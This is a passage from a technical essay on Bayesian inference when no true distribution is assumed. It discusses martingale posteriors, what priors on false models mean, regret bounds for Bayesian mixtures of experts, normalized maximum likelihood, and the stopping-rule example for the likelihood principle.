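With other rules, the simulation needs a condition to ensure that the shares converge. Fong and colleagues require the forecasts to form a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next forecast equals the current one. After 1101 the forecast is 2/3, and the next will be 5/7 with probability 2/3 or 4/7 with probability 1/3, so its expected value is also 2/3. This condition is weaker than exchangeability, but it still makes the forecasts and the simulated frequencies converge to the same limit with probability one.

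The table shows the method applied to the sequence 1101 with four rules that all meet the condition. The fading-memory rule's first forecast is 1/2, and each later forecast is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.1 times the latest term.

| Forecasting rule | Probability that the next term is 1 | Distribution of the long-run share of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 0.667 | Beta(4, 2), standard deviation 0.18 |
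| Share of ones so far | 0.75 | Beta(3, 1), standard deviation 0.19 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.5 | Exactly 1/2 |
| Fading memory | 0.582 | 1 with probability 0.582, otherwise 0 |

The rule that predicts a one with probability equal to the share of ones so far gives the Bayesian bootstrap. Its random weights come from drawing one of the four observations from an urn, putting it back with a copy, and repeating this forever. Fong and colleagues note that it is weak for continuous data because it gives probability zero to any value not yet seen.

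The other two rules are more worrying. A forecaster who always says 1/2 learns nothing from the data, yet ends up with no uncertainty about the long-run share. Fortini and Petrone recognise that small changes in the forecasts make the posterior narrow, whether they reflect knowledge or a failure to learn. The fading-memory rule is sensible for data that drift, but taken literally it implies that the stream will end up almost entirely ones or almost entirely zeros. Few people who use such a rule would bet on that. So a rule can be good for forecasting one step ahead and useless for simulating the distant future.

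The martingale condition also excludes some good forecasters. It implies that, given the past, every future term has the same distribution, but a forecaster who expects the terms to alternate gives the next two terms different distributions. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) treats the simulation as a method for arbitrary forecasting rules, and *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists extensions to time series, quantile regression and mixture models.

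How one interprets the simulated data determines whether the posterior still needs a true distribution. *Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* (2026) states the attractive version, in which the observed data create no uncertainty and only the unseen data need probabilities. But Fong and colleagues assume that an unknown true distribution $F_0$ generated the observations, and treat the forecast as the best estimate of it. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) also keeps a true distribution, and calls the forecasting rule a "predictive engine" that may differ from it. The posterior's behaviour then depends on the data the engine simulates.

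The calculation requires only the data and the rule, so a follower of de Finetti can drop $F_0$. The version for six items then gives coherent bets on something that people can count. The infinite version is harder to accept, because it concerns a limit that no finite number of real observations can affect. De Finetti made the same complaint about limiting frequencies.

### What a prior on a false model can mean

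Most analysts still start from models and priors, and many are sure that all their models are false. Olav Vassend, in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), shows that this conflicts with the usual meaning of a prior. If a prior is the probability that a hypothesis is true, and the analyst knows that each hypothesis is false, then the axioms of probability require every prior to be zero, and Bayes' rule cannot update any of them.

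Vassend's example is a formula that predicts a tropical storm's maximum wind speed from its minimum pressure. Its derivation uses physically impossible assumptions, so meteorologists know before collecting any data that no choice of its parameters gives the true relationship. Some statisticians suggest giving models odds instead of probabilities, to avoid claiming that one of them is true. But Vassend asks what odds of 5 to 1 between two models could mean if neither is true.

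De Finetti avoids the conflict because he treats the prior as part of a formula for betting rates on observations, not as a belief that a model is true. However, someone who thinks the coin model is badly wrong probably wouldn't bet at the rates it implies. If they suspect alternation, for example, they will not want to give 1101 and 0111 the same probability. So for de Finetti, the trouble with a "false" model is that it misstates the analyst's beliefs, and the remedy is to change the forecasts.

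Stephen Walker suggested in 2013 that the prior should express belief about the pseudo-true parameter, the value closest to the truth. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* builds on this but replaces the truth with the analyst's own fully considered beliefs. This suits a follower of de Finetti, but it makes the prior a forecast of the analyst's own future opinions.

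Vassend objects that Walker's prior is about which rate is closest, while the likelihood is about the rate itself. Saying that 0.1 is the closest rate does not give a probability for every call length, as saying that the rate is 0.1 would. Multiplying the two therefore has no clear justification, and at the call centre it produced intervals that were much too narrow.

Vassend's own proposal is close to Walker's. Vassend interprets the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those on the list, but still assigns that probability to the hypothesis itself rather than to a separate statement about closeness. The analyst chooses what "closest" means. Suppose the true relationship between pressure and wind speed is a gentle curve, and the hypotheses are straight lines. An engineer designing a building cares about a line's largest error, so very steep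 lines should get probability zero. For someone who cared only about a line's smallest error, any line that crossed the curve would be perfect, and steep lines should get more weight because they are more likely to cross it. So a rational prior depends on the analyst's goals as well as their knowledge.

This gives the prior a meaning, but it doesn't justify the posterior. Vassend leaves the likelihood aside and accepts that, on this reading, it may sometimes be rational to update by something other than Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule gives the right belief about closeness only to someone whose forecasts already match the model's, as the alternating sequence shows. If closeness means total log loss on a long run of terms, the closest coin model is the one whose $\theta$ equals the share of ones, so defining it requires no true distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, someone with exchangeable beliefs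 can use Bayes' rule to update their belief about this share. But someone who is sure that the sequence alternates is also sure that the closest value is 1/2, while the coin model's posterior after 100 terms still leaves the value uncertain.

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, reads all the probabilities in a Bayesian analysis as conditional on a supposition. One can know that a die is biased and still suppose that it is fair, and under that supposition two sixes in two rolls have probability 1/36. (De Finetti would not accept this, because he allowed conditioning only on events that someone could verify.) A prior on $\theta$ is likewise a degree of belief under the supposition that one of the coin models is true. The prior and likelihood then concern the same hypotheses, so Sprenger avoids the mismatch in Walker's proposal.

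The supposition fixes the likelihoods but not the priors, so it doesn't settle how biased a coin would have been if it had produced the alternating sequence. Vassend suggests considering the possible world most similar to ours in which some coin model is true, and argues that any ranking of worlds by similarity corresponds to a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth. The two proposals would then be equivalent. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, agrees with the basic idea but finds that the technical details need correction.

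The larger difficulty is applying conclusions drawn under the supposition to the real world. If a coin produced the first 100 terms, 0.5 is a reasonable probability for a one on term 101. But someone who can see that the terms alternate shouldn't bet at that rate. Sprenger argues that highly idealised models can still guide predictions and decisions, but an analyst can't tell from the supposition alone when to trust them. Of these answers, Sprenger's best explains the calculation and de Finetti's the forecasts, provided the analyst really would bet on them.

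### Hypotheses that arrive during the inquiry

Suppose the statistician with the coin model thinks of alternation only after seeing six terms. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot then give alternation any weight, because its prior weight was zero. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism to fix this. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) describe and test their proposal in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*.

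In one version, the analyst reserves an unspecified amount of prior probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which covers everything nobody has thought of yet. The analyst then gives part of that probability to each new hypothesis. The catch-all makes no definite forecasts, so its likelihood remains a symbol in the formulas. Another version drops the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on the current list of hypotheses. When a new hypothesis arrives, the analyst gives it any posterior weight $p$ and multiplies the other weights by $1-p$.

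The danger is that someone can always invent a hypothesis that fits the past data perfectly. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed 20 times, and someone then proposes that the exact string of results was inevitable. This hypothesis gives the string probability one, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives it about one in a million. With a prior weight of 0.01, the new hypothesis would be favored over the fair coin by about 10,000 to 1. Later tosses will soon refute it, but by then someone may have proposed another. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that such streams of false hypotheses prevent any of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions from guaranteeing that the forecasts approach those of the true hypothesis, even when it is on the list.

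Their solution is to stop new hypotheses from getting credit for old data. A new hypothesis receives a limited prior, and its likelihood on past data is set equal to the probability that the analyst's earlier forecasts gave those data. If alternation is added after six terms with a prior weight of 0.01, its probability therefore starts at 1%. It rises to 17% after ten terms and passes 50% at the thirteenth. If alternation had been included from the start with the same prior, its probability after ten terms would have been 97%.

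The restored guarantee holds with probability one under the true hypothesis, so it doesn't help someone who thinks no hypothesis is true. The rule for old data is still useful to them, because it prevents hindsight from being counted as successful prediction. But the rule doesn't indicate when to look for a new hypothesis or where to find one.

### Coherent forecasts can be bad

A forecaster who gives the wrong digit probability 0.99 at every term of the alternating sequence is coherent, because their rates for zero and one add up to one. Over 100 terms their total log loss is 461 nats, compared with 69 for saying 1/2 each time, and at their own rates they would pay 99 liras for each of 100 bets that never pay out. A second forecaster gives the right digit 0.95 and the wrong digit 0.10. These rates add up to more than one, so the second forecaster is incoherent and an opponent can take 5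 liras from them at every term, but they are still the better person to ask about the next digit.

De Finetti could reply that coherence was never meant to pick good forecasts, just as logic was never meant to pick true premises. That is a fair defence of coherence, but it means that a theory of good forecasting needs something more. The convergence of forecasts and frequencies under exchangeability isn't enough, because it holds with probability one only under the forecaster's own beliefs. A forecaster whose beliefs are exchangeable can't learn from coherence alone that the data may behave like the doubling-block sequence.

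In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Lin (2025) proposes adding requirements on the posterior and working backwards to the priors that satisfy them. Coherence alone allows a person to start with an infinitesimal belief that all ravens are black, one greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. No finite number of black ravens would then raise that belief to 1/2. Lin discusses a norm of open-mindedness that rules this out by requiring that, for each possible answer to a question, some possible evidence would make that answer more probable than not. A stronger norm requires belief in the true answer to approach certainty as evidence accumulates, in every possible world that fits the background assumptions.

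This norm can work without a true distribution, because "all ravens are black" and "this sequence alternates forever" are true or false whether or not a probability law governs the ravens or the sequence. Unlike the statistician who uses only the coin model, the statistician who gives strict alternation a prior weight of 0.01 and the coin model the rest satisfies the norm for the question of whether the sequence alternates forever. The weight of alternation tends to one if the pattern continues and falls to zero as soon as it breaks.

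A forecaster whose beliefs eventually converge can still make very many bad forecasts first. Suppose the forecaster who gives the wrong digit probability 0.99 had reserved a prior weight of $10^{-2{,}000{,}000}$ for strict alternation. Their belief in alternation would eventually approach certainty, but only after about a million bad forecasts.

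## The view that models are experts whose forecasts are weighted

On this view, each model is an expert and Bayes' rule combines the experts' forecasts. The aim is low regret, which means a total loss not much greater than the best expert's on the same data. Coherence does not limit how badly a forecaster with poor initial beliefs can do, but Bayes' rule limits how much worse they can do than the best expert. Anyone with a record of the forecasts and the outcomes can calculate the regret, whether the outcomes came from a coin, a stock exchange or an adversary trying to make the forecasts fail.

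### A bound for every sequence

Take a finite or countable list of experts with prior weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that add up to one. If expert $k$ gives the data $x$ probability $p_k(x)$, the Bayesian mixture gives them

$$m(x) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(x).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term, and $m(x) \ge w_j\,p_j(x)$ for every expert $j$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

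$$-\ln m(x) \;\le\; -\ln p_j(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w_j}.$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss, because $m(x)$ is the product of its successive forecasts. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds expert $j$'s by at most $\ln(1/w_j)$ nats, on any sequence of any length. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, points out that for a countable list, the regret against each expert is at most a constant that doesn't grow with the data. Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on the speed of learning contains the same $\ln(1/w)$, but it bounds an average taken under a true model, which has to be on the list.

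The mixture's total loss also can't be lower than that of the best expert on the list, because a weighted average of the experts' probabilities for the data can't exceed the largest of them. If all the experts forecast poorly, the mixture does too.

An expert's posterior weight shrinks exponentially as its total loss grows, so on this view one can read the weights as a record of past performance rather than a judgment about which expert is true.

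The bound explains why the forecaster who gave strict alternation a prior weight of $10^{-2{,}000{,}000}$ made about a million bad forecasts. Minus the logarithm of that weight is 4.6 million nats, and each bad forecast added 4.6 nats to the loss. If an expert that always alternates has a prior weight of 0.01, and the coin model with a uniform prior has a weight of 0.99, the total loss on the alternating sequence is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, however long the sequence runs. Nearly all of this loss comes from the first ten terms, and the next ninety add less than 0.04 nats in total. If the data hadn't alternated, including the extra expert would have added at most $\ln(1/0.99)$, or 0.01 nats, to the loss.

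### Experts with a continuous parameter

The bound is no direct help with the coin model, because a uniform prior gives every single value of $\theta$ weight zero. But one can work out the regret exactly. In hindsight, the best constant chance for a string with $k$ ones in $n$ terms is $k/n$. Dividing the probability it gives the string by the mixture's $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$ and taking the logarithm gives a regret of

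$$\ln\left[(n+1)\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-k}\right].$$

Everything after the factor $n+1$ is the binomial probability of $k$ ones, so it is at most one. The regret is therefore at most $\ln(n+1)$, and it reaches that value only when all the terms are the same. For 100 terms the worst case is $\ln 101$, about 4.6 nats. For the first 100 terms of the alternating sequence, the binomial probability is 0.0796, so the regret is 2.1 nats. The rule of succession loses 71.4 nats on these terms, and the best constant chance loses 69.3.

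The doubling-block sequence is no harder. The regret is 3.3 nats after 1,023 terms and 3.6 after 2,047. The posterior was badly wrong about the future share of ones, but the forecasts did almost as well as the best constant chance because no constant chance does well on this sequence.

For smooth families in general, the regret grows like $(d/2)\ln n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, give the approximation

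$$\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \ln\frac{\sqrt{\det \hat V}}{w(\hat\theta)},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best parameter in hindsight, $w(\hat\theta)$ is the prior density there, and $\hat V$ is the curvature of the average log loss at that point. The derivation replaces the likelihood near its peak with a normal curve, as the proof of Chen's theorem does with the posterior. One can see where the $\tfrac12 \ln n$ comes from by going back to the bound for a list. With $n$ observations, the experts that do about as well as the best one lie within roughly $1/\sqrt n$ of it in each parameter. Their combined prior weight is thus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ per parameter, and minus the logarithm of that is $\tfrac12\ln n$ plus a constant. For 100 alternating terms the approximation gives 2.08 nats, the same as the exact regret to two decimal places.

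The approximation requires the best parameter to lie away from the edge of the parameter space, the prior density to be positive at that parameter, and the likelihood to have a single sharp peak. A string of 100 zeros breaks the first condition, and the uniform prior's regret then grows like $\ln n$ instead of $\tfrac12\ln n$. The usual remedy is the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For the coin this is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its regret on 100 alternating terms is 2.5 nats, slightly worse than the uniform prior's 2.1, but its worst case over strings of that length is 2.9, compared with 4.6 for the uniform prior. Its regret is still a little too high at the edges, where Takeuchi and Barron recommend even more prior weight.

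Another difficulty arises outside exponential families, where the curvature $\hat V$ on a particular sequence can differ from the Fisher information, its average value if the expert's forecasts were right. For example, a Cauchy model with an unknown centre has Fisher information 1/2, but if all the observations are equal the curvature is 2, which adds $\tfrac12\ln 4$, or 0.69 nats, to the regret of the Jeffreys prior. Takeuchi and Barron find that in families like this no prior confined to the family attains the lowest possible worst-case regret, even for long sequences. They solve this by giving a small share of the prior weight to experts from outside the family.

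The data need not resemble the experts. Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues (2013), in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families*, stress that only the experts treat the observations as independent and identically distributed, and that the data need not be. The stronger argument for this view is that allowing for any sequence of data worsens the achievable guarantee very little. Takeuchi and Barron compare the worst-case loss over all sequences with the worst average loss when a member of the family generates the data, measuring both against the best parameter in hindsight. For parameters away from the edge, the best achievable values agree in the limit.

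### The prediction game

Clarke and Chanda describe the problem as a game between a Forecaster and Nature. In each round, the experts announce their probabilities for the next outcome, and the Forecaster combines them into a single forecast $q$. Nature sees these forecasts and then produces an outcome $y$ by any mechanism, random or not. The Forecaster's loss for the round is $\ln(1/q(y))$. The Forecaster wants a total loss only slightly larger than the best expert's.

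How small can the Forecaster make the worst possible regret? Yuri Shtarkov, an information theorist, answered this in 1987 for a game of known length $n$. For each string $x$, let $M(x)$ be the highest probability that any expert gives it. These numbers add up to more than one unless the experts all agree, so divide them by their sum:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{M(x)}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{x} M(x).$$

This distribution is the Shtarkov solution, also known as normalized maximum likelihood. Its regret is $\ln(M(x)/q^*(x)) = \ln S$ on every string. Because probabilities sum to one, any other forecaster must give some string a lower probability than $q^*$ does, and its regret on that string exceeds $\ln S$. So $\ln S$ is the minimax regret, the lowest worst-case regret that any forecaster can guarantee. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) give the theorem in this form in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*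 and note that the optimal strategy is unique.

When the experts are coins and the sequence has two terms, the best coin for 00 never produces a 1, so it gives 00 probability 1. The best coin for 01 is fair.

| String | Best coin | Shtarkov solution | Regret | Uniform prior | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 or 11 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1/3 | 1.10 |
| 01 or 10 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1/6 | 0.41 |

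Here $S$ is 2.5, so the minimax regret is $\ln 2.5$, or 0.92 nats, while the uniform prior's worst-case regret is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. The uniform prior does better than the minimax forecast on mixed strings and worse on constant ones. For 100 terms, the minimax regret is about 2.6 nats, compared with worst-case regrets of 2.9 for the Jeffreys prior and 4.6 for the uniform prior.

A defect of the Shtarkov solution is that a forecaster has to know when the game will end in order to play optimally. For three terms, the best coin for each string gives 000 and 111 probability one and each of the six other strings probability 4/27, so $S$ is 26/9. The solution gives 000 probability 0.346 and 001 probability 0.051, so it gives two opening zeros a probability of 0.397. The solution for two terms gave them 0.400. The optimal forecast for the second term therefore depends on whether there will be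 a third.

The solutions for games of different lengths fail Kolmogorov's marginalisation condition, so they don't form one stochastic process. Clarke and Chanda conjecture that this holds in general, and the arithmetic above proves it for coins. Bartlett and colleagues prove that whenever the Shtarkov solution exists for a one-parameter exponential family, it depends on the length of the game and so can't match a Bayesian mixture with a fixed prior.

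The Shtarkov solution can match a mixture if the prior can change with the length of the sequence. For two terms, a prior weight of 0.3 on $\theta = 0$, 0.4 on $\theta = 1/2$ and 0.3 on $\theta = 1$ reproduces the solution exactly. For three terms, the weights become 0.295, 0.410 and 0.295. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) gives a general version, in which some weights may have to be negative. For long games, the optimal coin forecasts for the opening terms approach those of the Jeffreys prior, which gives two opening zeros probability 0.375.

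The sum $S$ can also be infinite, and then no forecaster can guarantee finite regret. This happens for normal experts with variance 1 and an unrestricted mean. (Clarke and Chanda report a finite constant for this case, but their calculation omits the integral over the sample average, which diverges.) If the data's average is restricted to an interval of length 10, the minimax regret is exactly $\tfrac12\ln(n/2\pi) + \ln 10$, or 3.7 nats for 100 observations. Bartlett and colleagues study another solution, which is to start scoring only after the first few observations. The Jeffreys prior is then exactly optimal for three types of family, including the normal and gamma families, whatever the length of the game.

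### What a prior means among experts

The weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give a forecaster the smallest worst-case regret over exactly two terms, but they would be a bad choice for 100. If 25 of the 100 terms were ones, only the fair coin would keep any weight, and the regret would be 14 nats. These weights show that a prior can be good or bad here without describing anyone's beliefs about a coin.

Clarke and Chanda say that the status of the prior is unclear in this setting, but that one can regard it as a "pre-data preference for some experts over others", perhaps because some seem more reliable. The mixture bound shows how this preference affects regret, which is at most 4.6 nats if the expert that turns out to be best had a prior weight of 0.01, and at most 0.69 nats if its weight was 0.5.

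These allowances trade off against one another. Suppose each expert is certain of a different sequence, and the forecaster wants a regret of at most $b_j$ against expert $j$. The forecaster must then give expert $j$'s sequence a probability of at least $e^{-b_j}$. Since the probabilities of different sequences can't add up to more than one,

$$\sum_j e^{-b_j} \le 1.$$

Setting $w_j = e^{-b_j}$ turns the allowances into prior weights. These weights have to add up to one because a forecaster can't guarantee low regret against every expert. However, the regret bound grows slowly with the number of experts. With equal weights, it is 6.9 nats for a thousand experts and 13.8 for a million.

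This reading avoids Vassend's problem that an analyst who knows every model to be false should give them all probability zero. The analyst can give an expert a weight of 0.01 while being certain that the expert's model is false, because the weight isn't the probability that the model is true. The reading also justifies Bayes' rule, since the guarantee follows from using the rule. The rule was hard to justify under the readings based on closeness to the truth. However, this reading offers no guidance on which experts to favour. In practice, as Clarke and Chanda admit, there is seldom a real panel of experts, and the analyst just picks a parametric family.

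One can also build a preference into Shtarkov's solution by replacing $M(x)$ with the largest value of prior weight times probability. A mixture adds up these products, while the Shtarkov form takes only the largest. Shiffrin, Chandramouli and Grünwald illustrate the difference with simple tables in *Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes*. In one example, the experts are eleven equally weighted coins with chances of success 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1, and the outcome is the number of successes in ten trials. The mixture gives zero successes a probability of 0.136 and three successes 0.083, while the Shtarkov form gives them 0.215 and 0.057. The Shtarkov form puts more probability on outcomes that some expert predicts with great confidence, because a forecaster could fall furthest behind that expert on those outcomes.

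### Larger classes and sharper bounds

Much of the recent work on regret concerns experts more complicated than coins. Liu and colleagues study forecasts that use side information, such as the weather map before each day's rain forecast. Nature may choose each piece of information based on earlier outcomes. They prove that the minimax regret is still the logarithm of a Shtarkov sum, taken over the worst plan Nature could follow for revealing the information.

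For example, suppose there are two rounds, each in one of two cities, and each expert assigns a separate, fixed chance of rain to each city. If both rounds are in the same city, the sum is 2.5, as before. If they are in different cities, every pair of outcomes is predicted perfectly by some expert, so the sum is 4 and the minimax regret is $\ln 4$. The forecaster can achieve that regret by giving rain a chance of 1/2 both times, so the experts do not help yet.

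*On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin, 2025) bounds the regret for classes of experts too rich to describe with finitely many parameters. The bound depends on how many forecasters it takes to approximate every expert to within a distance $\alpha$. If the logarithm of that number grows like $\alpha^{-p}$ with $p$ no greater than 2, the regret grows no faster than $n^{p/(p+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For $p = 1$ this is the cube root of $n$, which grows much faster than $\ln n$ but slowly enough for the regret per term to vanish. However, for renewal processes, in which the gaps between ones are independent draws from a single distribution, the regret is known to grow like $\sqrt n$, but this method can't give a bound better than linear.

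For simple experts, a well-chosen prior can keep regret far below $\tfrac12\ln n$ on many sequences while still limiting it on the rest. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (Agrawal and Ramdas, 2026) studies a bettor who challenges the claim that observations between 0 and 1 have mean $m_0$. Each round multiplies the bettor's wealth by $1 - \lambda(x - m_0)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size and direction of the bet. If the data are zeros and ones, each fixed bet corresponds to a coin expert, and the logarithm of the bettor's wealth is the log loss of the coin with $\theta = m_0$ minus that expert's loss. The regret of a mixture of bets therefore equals the regret of the corresponding mixture of coin experts.

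Their prior covers every admissible bet but puts much of its weight near $\lambda = 0$. The regret is at most of order $\ln n$ on every sequence. On sequences where the bettor's wealth stays bounded, it is eventually at most about $\ln\ln V_n$, where $V_n$ is the sum of the squared distances from $m_0$ and must grow without limit. The regret is smaller on these sequences because the best bet in hindsight is close to zero when no bet is very profitable, and this prior gives the bets around it a weight of roughly $1/\ln n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. For a million zeros and ones with $m_0 = 1/2$, $\ln\ln V_n$ is 2.5, while $\tfrac12\ln n$ is 6.9.

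Agrawal and Ramdas call sequences with bounded wealth "typical", but such sequences needn't be random. The alternating sequence is typical when $m_0 = 1/2$, since no constant bet makes money on it for long. The doubling-block sequence isn't typical, because each long run makes some bet very profitable. Only the $\ln n$ bound therefore applies to it. Agrawal and Ramdas use probability only to show that the set of typical sequences has probability one if the claimed mean is right.

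The result depends on the data being bounded. *Eventually LIL Regret* (2025) finds that for unbounded data, a similar prior has very low regret on typical sequences, but its regret can grow in proportion to $n$ on others. A forecaster unsure which of two priors to use can give each half the weight. The bound for a list then guarantees a total loss at most 0.69 nats above the better prior's. Agrawal and Ramdas use this kind of hedge to combine the strengths of different strategies.

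Some recent regret bounds still assume a true distribution. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, shows that a Bayesian mixture with Gaussian priors attains the best possible order of regret when each outcome depends on all past inputs. This regret is an average under a source with exactly that structure, and it compares the mixture's forecasts with the source's own probabilities. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) contrasts data generated by a member of the class, for which the minimax learner is a Bayesian mixture, with arbitrary sequences, for which it is the Shtarkov solution.

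### Low regret with bad forecasts

A forecaster can have low regret and still forecast badly, because regret depends on the comparison class. On the first 1,023 terms of the doubling-block sequence, the coin model's regret is 3.3 nats, but this is relative to the best constant chance, which itself loses 651 nats. An expert that assigns probability 1/2 to the first term, and then probability 0.99 to a repeat of the previous digit, loses only 52 nats because the digit changes just nine times. A mixture that includes this expert with prior weight 0.01 loses at most 57 nats.

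One still has to choose the experts, because comparing the forecaster with every possible expert gives no useful regret bound. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, explains why with an opponent who, like the data generator that responded to the rule of succession, always produces whichever digit the forecaster thought less likely. Any forecaster then loses at least $\ln 2$ per term. With an expert for every possible string of $n$ digits, the minimax regret is therefore $n\ln 2$, which a forecaster can achieve by saying 1/2 every time. A useful bound requires a judgement about which patterns are worth looking for, which no theorem about regret supplies.

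A forecaster with low regret under log loss may also have high regret under a different loss. Suppose the forecaster has to name the next digit, with a loss of 1 for each mistake. The obvious approach is to name the digit that the rule of succession makes more probable. On the alternating sequence, zeros lead after every odd number of terms, so the forecaster names 0 and the next digit is 1. After every even number the forecast is tied, and if the forecaster breaks ties by naming 1, the next digit is 0. All 100 guesses are wrong, while someone who always named the same digit would have made 50 mistakes. The regret is 2.1 nats in log loss but 50 in mistakes, and the regret in mistakes grows in proportion to $n$. If the forecaster instead guesses at random, using the forecast probabilities, the expected number of mistakes falls to 51.

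Clarke and Chanda don't trust the spread of Shtarkov's solution when the data have no distribution, so they keep only its most probable value as a point prediction, and they compare such predictions with other methods on real data. But the minimax guarantee applies to the full set of probabilities and doesn't carry over to the most probable value. With coin experts, that value is the digit that has come up more often, so it gives the same wrong guesses on the alternating sequence. The point predictions may do well in practice, but the regret bound wouldn't explain why.

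### Classes that defeat every mixture

For a countable list of experts, a mixture's regret per term always tends to zero. With uncountably many experts, it may not, even when some other forecaster's regret per term does. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko constructs a class of experts for which one forecaster has vanishing regret per term on all data, while every Bayesian mixture of these experts, whatever its prior, has regret that grows in proportion to the number of terms $n$ on some sequence.

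The construction uses three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, and a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3. A sequence of 0s and 1s is typical of the coin if its share of 1s approaches 1/3 fast enough, and each typical sequence has its own expert. While the data match the expert's sequence, the expert forecasts with the coin's probabilities. Once they differ, it assigns probability 1 to the symbol 2 at every later step.

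On its own sequence an expert loses about 0.64 nats per term. A forecaster can match the best expert on these sequences by ignoring the experts and using the coin, which gives the same loss. Ryabko's full forecaster also reserves some weight for data that end in an endless run of 2s. A mixture of the experts can't match the best expert. Suppose its prior spreads weight over the sequences according to the coin's probabilities, and the latest term was a one. Two thirds of the remaining weight then belongs to experts whose sequences had a zero in that place, and all of them now predict a 2. The mixture therefore gives probability 2/3 to a 2, which never occurs in these sequences.

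Other priors do no better on average. There are roughly $e^{0.64n}$ typical strings of length $n$, so the prior weight on the experts that still match the data shrinks at about $e^{-0.64n}$. This adds to the 0.64 nats per term that the experts lose, bringing the mixture's loss to 1.27 nats per term. Giving each of the three symbols probability 1/3 would have a loss of only 1.10.

Ryabko argues that the problem isn't peculiar to Bayesian methods. Each expert already gives its own sequence so little probability that any further penalty does serious harm, and every standard way of combining experts imposes one. The remedy is to add an expert from outside the class. If the plain coin were added with a prior weight of 0.01, the mixture's log loss on these sequences would be at most 4.6 nats above the coin's, but the statistician has to think of including the coin. Takeuchi and Barron's extra experts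 are a milder case, because the extra loss from staying inside the family is only a constant.

This example has limited importance, because nobody would choose such experts. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (Ryabko, 2011), an earlier paper, gives a condition under which some mixture does succeed. Roughly, the condition is that some countable set of experts comes arbitrarily close to every expert in the class, meaning that the difference in log loss per term is small on every sequence. The class of all processes with finite memory, in which the next outcome depends only on a fixed number of previous ones, meets this condition, so it has a forecaster with vanishing regret per term. No forecaster, Bayesian or not, achieves this for the class of all stationary processes, whose probabilities don't change over time, because that class is too large.

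Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, advises choosing a class large enough to contain the process that generates the data, because some mixture then always attains the lowest possible worst-case loss per term. This advice is sound for someone who thinks there is such a process and has some idea of its form. For anyone else, the only class certain to be large enough is the one that includes every possible sequence, which is useless.

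## Whether frequentist inference needs a distribution for the data

Regret bounds hold for any sequence of data, and the forecasters that achieve them needn't be Bayesian. This fits poorly with Clarke and Chanda's claim, made in favor of the deterministic-input view, that Bayesians can work with data that have no distribution and frequentists can't.

Frequentists derive the sampling distribution from a probability model for the data generator. Clarke and Chanda argue that without such a model there is no sampling distribution, so "it is unclear how frequentist methods can be applied at all". They add that frequentists have nothing like Chen's theorem on the shape of posteriors for fixed data.

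### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose 12 tosses of a coin give 9 heads and 3 tails, and someone wants to know whether the coin favours heads. A frequentist might calculate a p-value, which is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as favourable to heads as this one.

If the plan was to toss 12 times, the results that count are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. Their total probability is

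$$\frac{220 + 66 + 12 + 1}{4096} \approx 0.073.$$

If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the results that count are those in which the third tail comes on toss 12 or later. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which has probability

$$\frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2048} \approx 0.033.$$

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the second p-value is significant and the first isn't, although the tosses are the same.

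The posterior doesn't depend on the plan. The probability of the result is $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the first plan and $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the second, and the constants cancel in Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(10, 4) under both plans, and the posterior probability that $\theta$ is at most 1/2 is 0.046.

This is an instance of the likelihood principle, which holds that two results give the same evidence about $\theta$ if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. Allan Birnbaum showed in 1962 that this principle follows from two others that many frequentists find reasonable. One is that a summary containing all the information about $\theta$ is as good as the full data. The other is that if a lottery decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that was run matters.

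Bayesians satisfy the likelihood principle only if their prior doesn't depend on the plan. The Jeffreys prior does, because the Fisher information differs between the two plans. After these 12 tosses, it gives the next head a probability of 0.731 if the plan was to toss 12 times, and 0.760 if the plan was to stop at the third tail.

### Why critics count this as a cost

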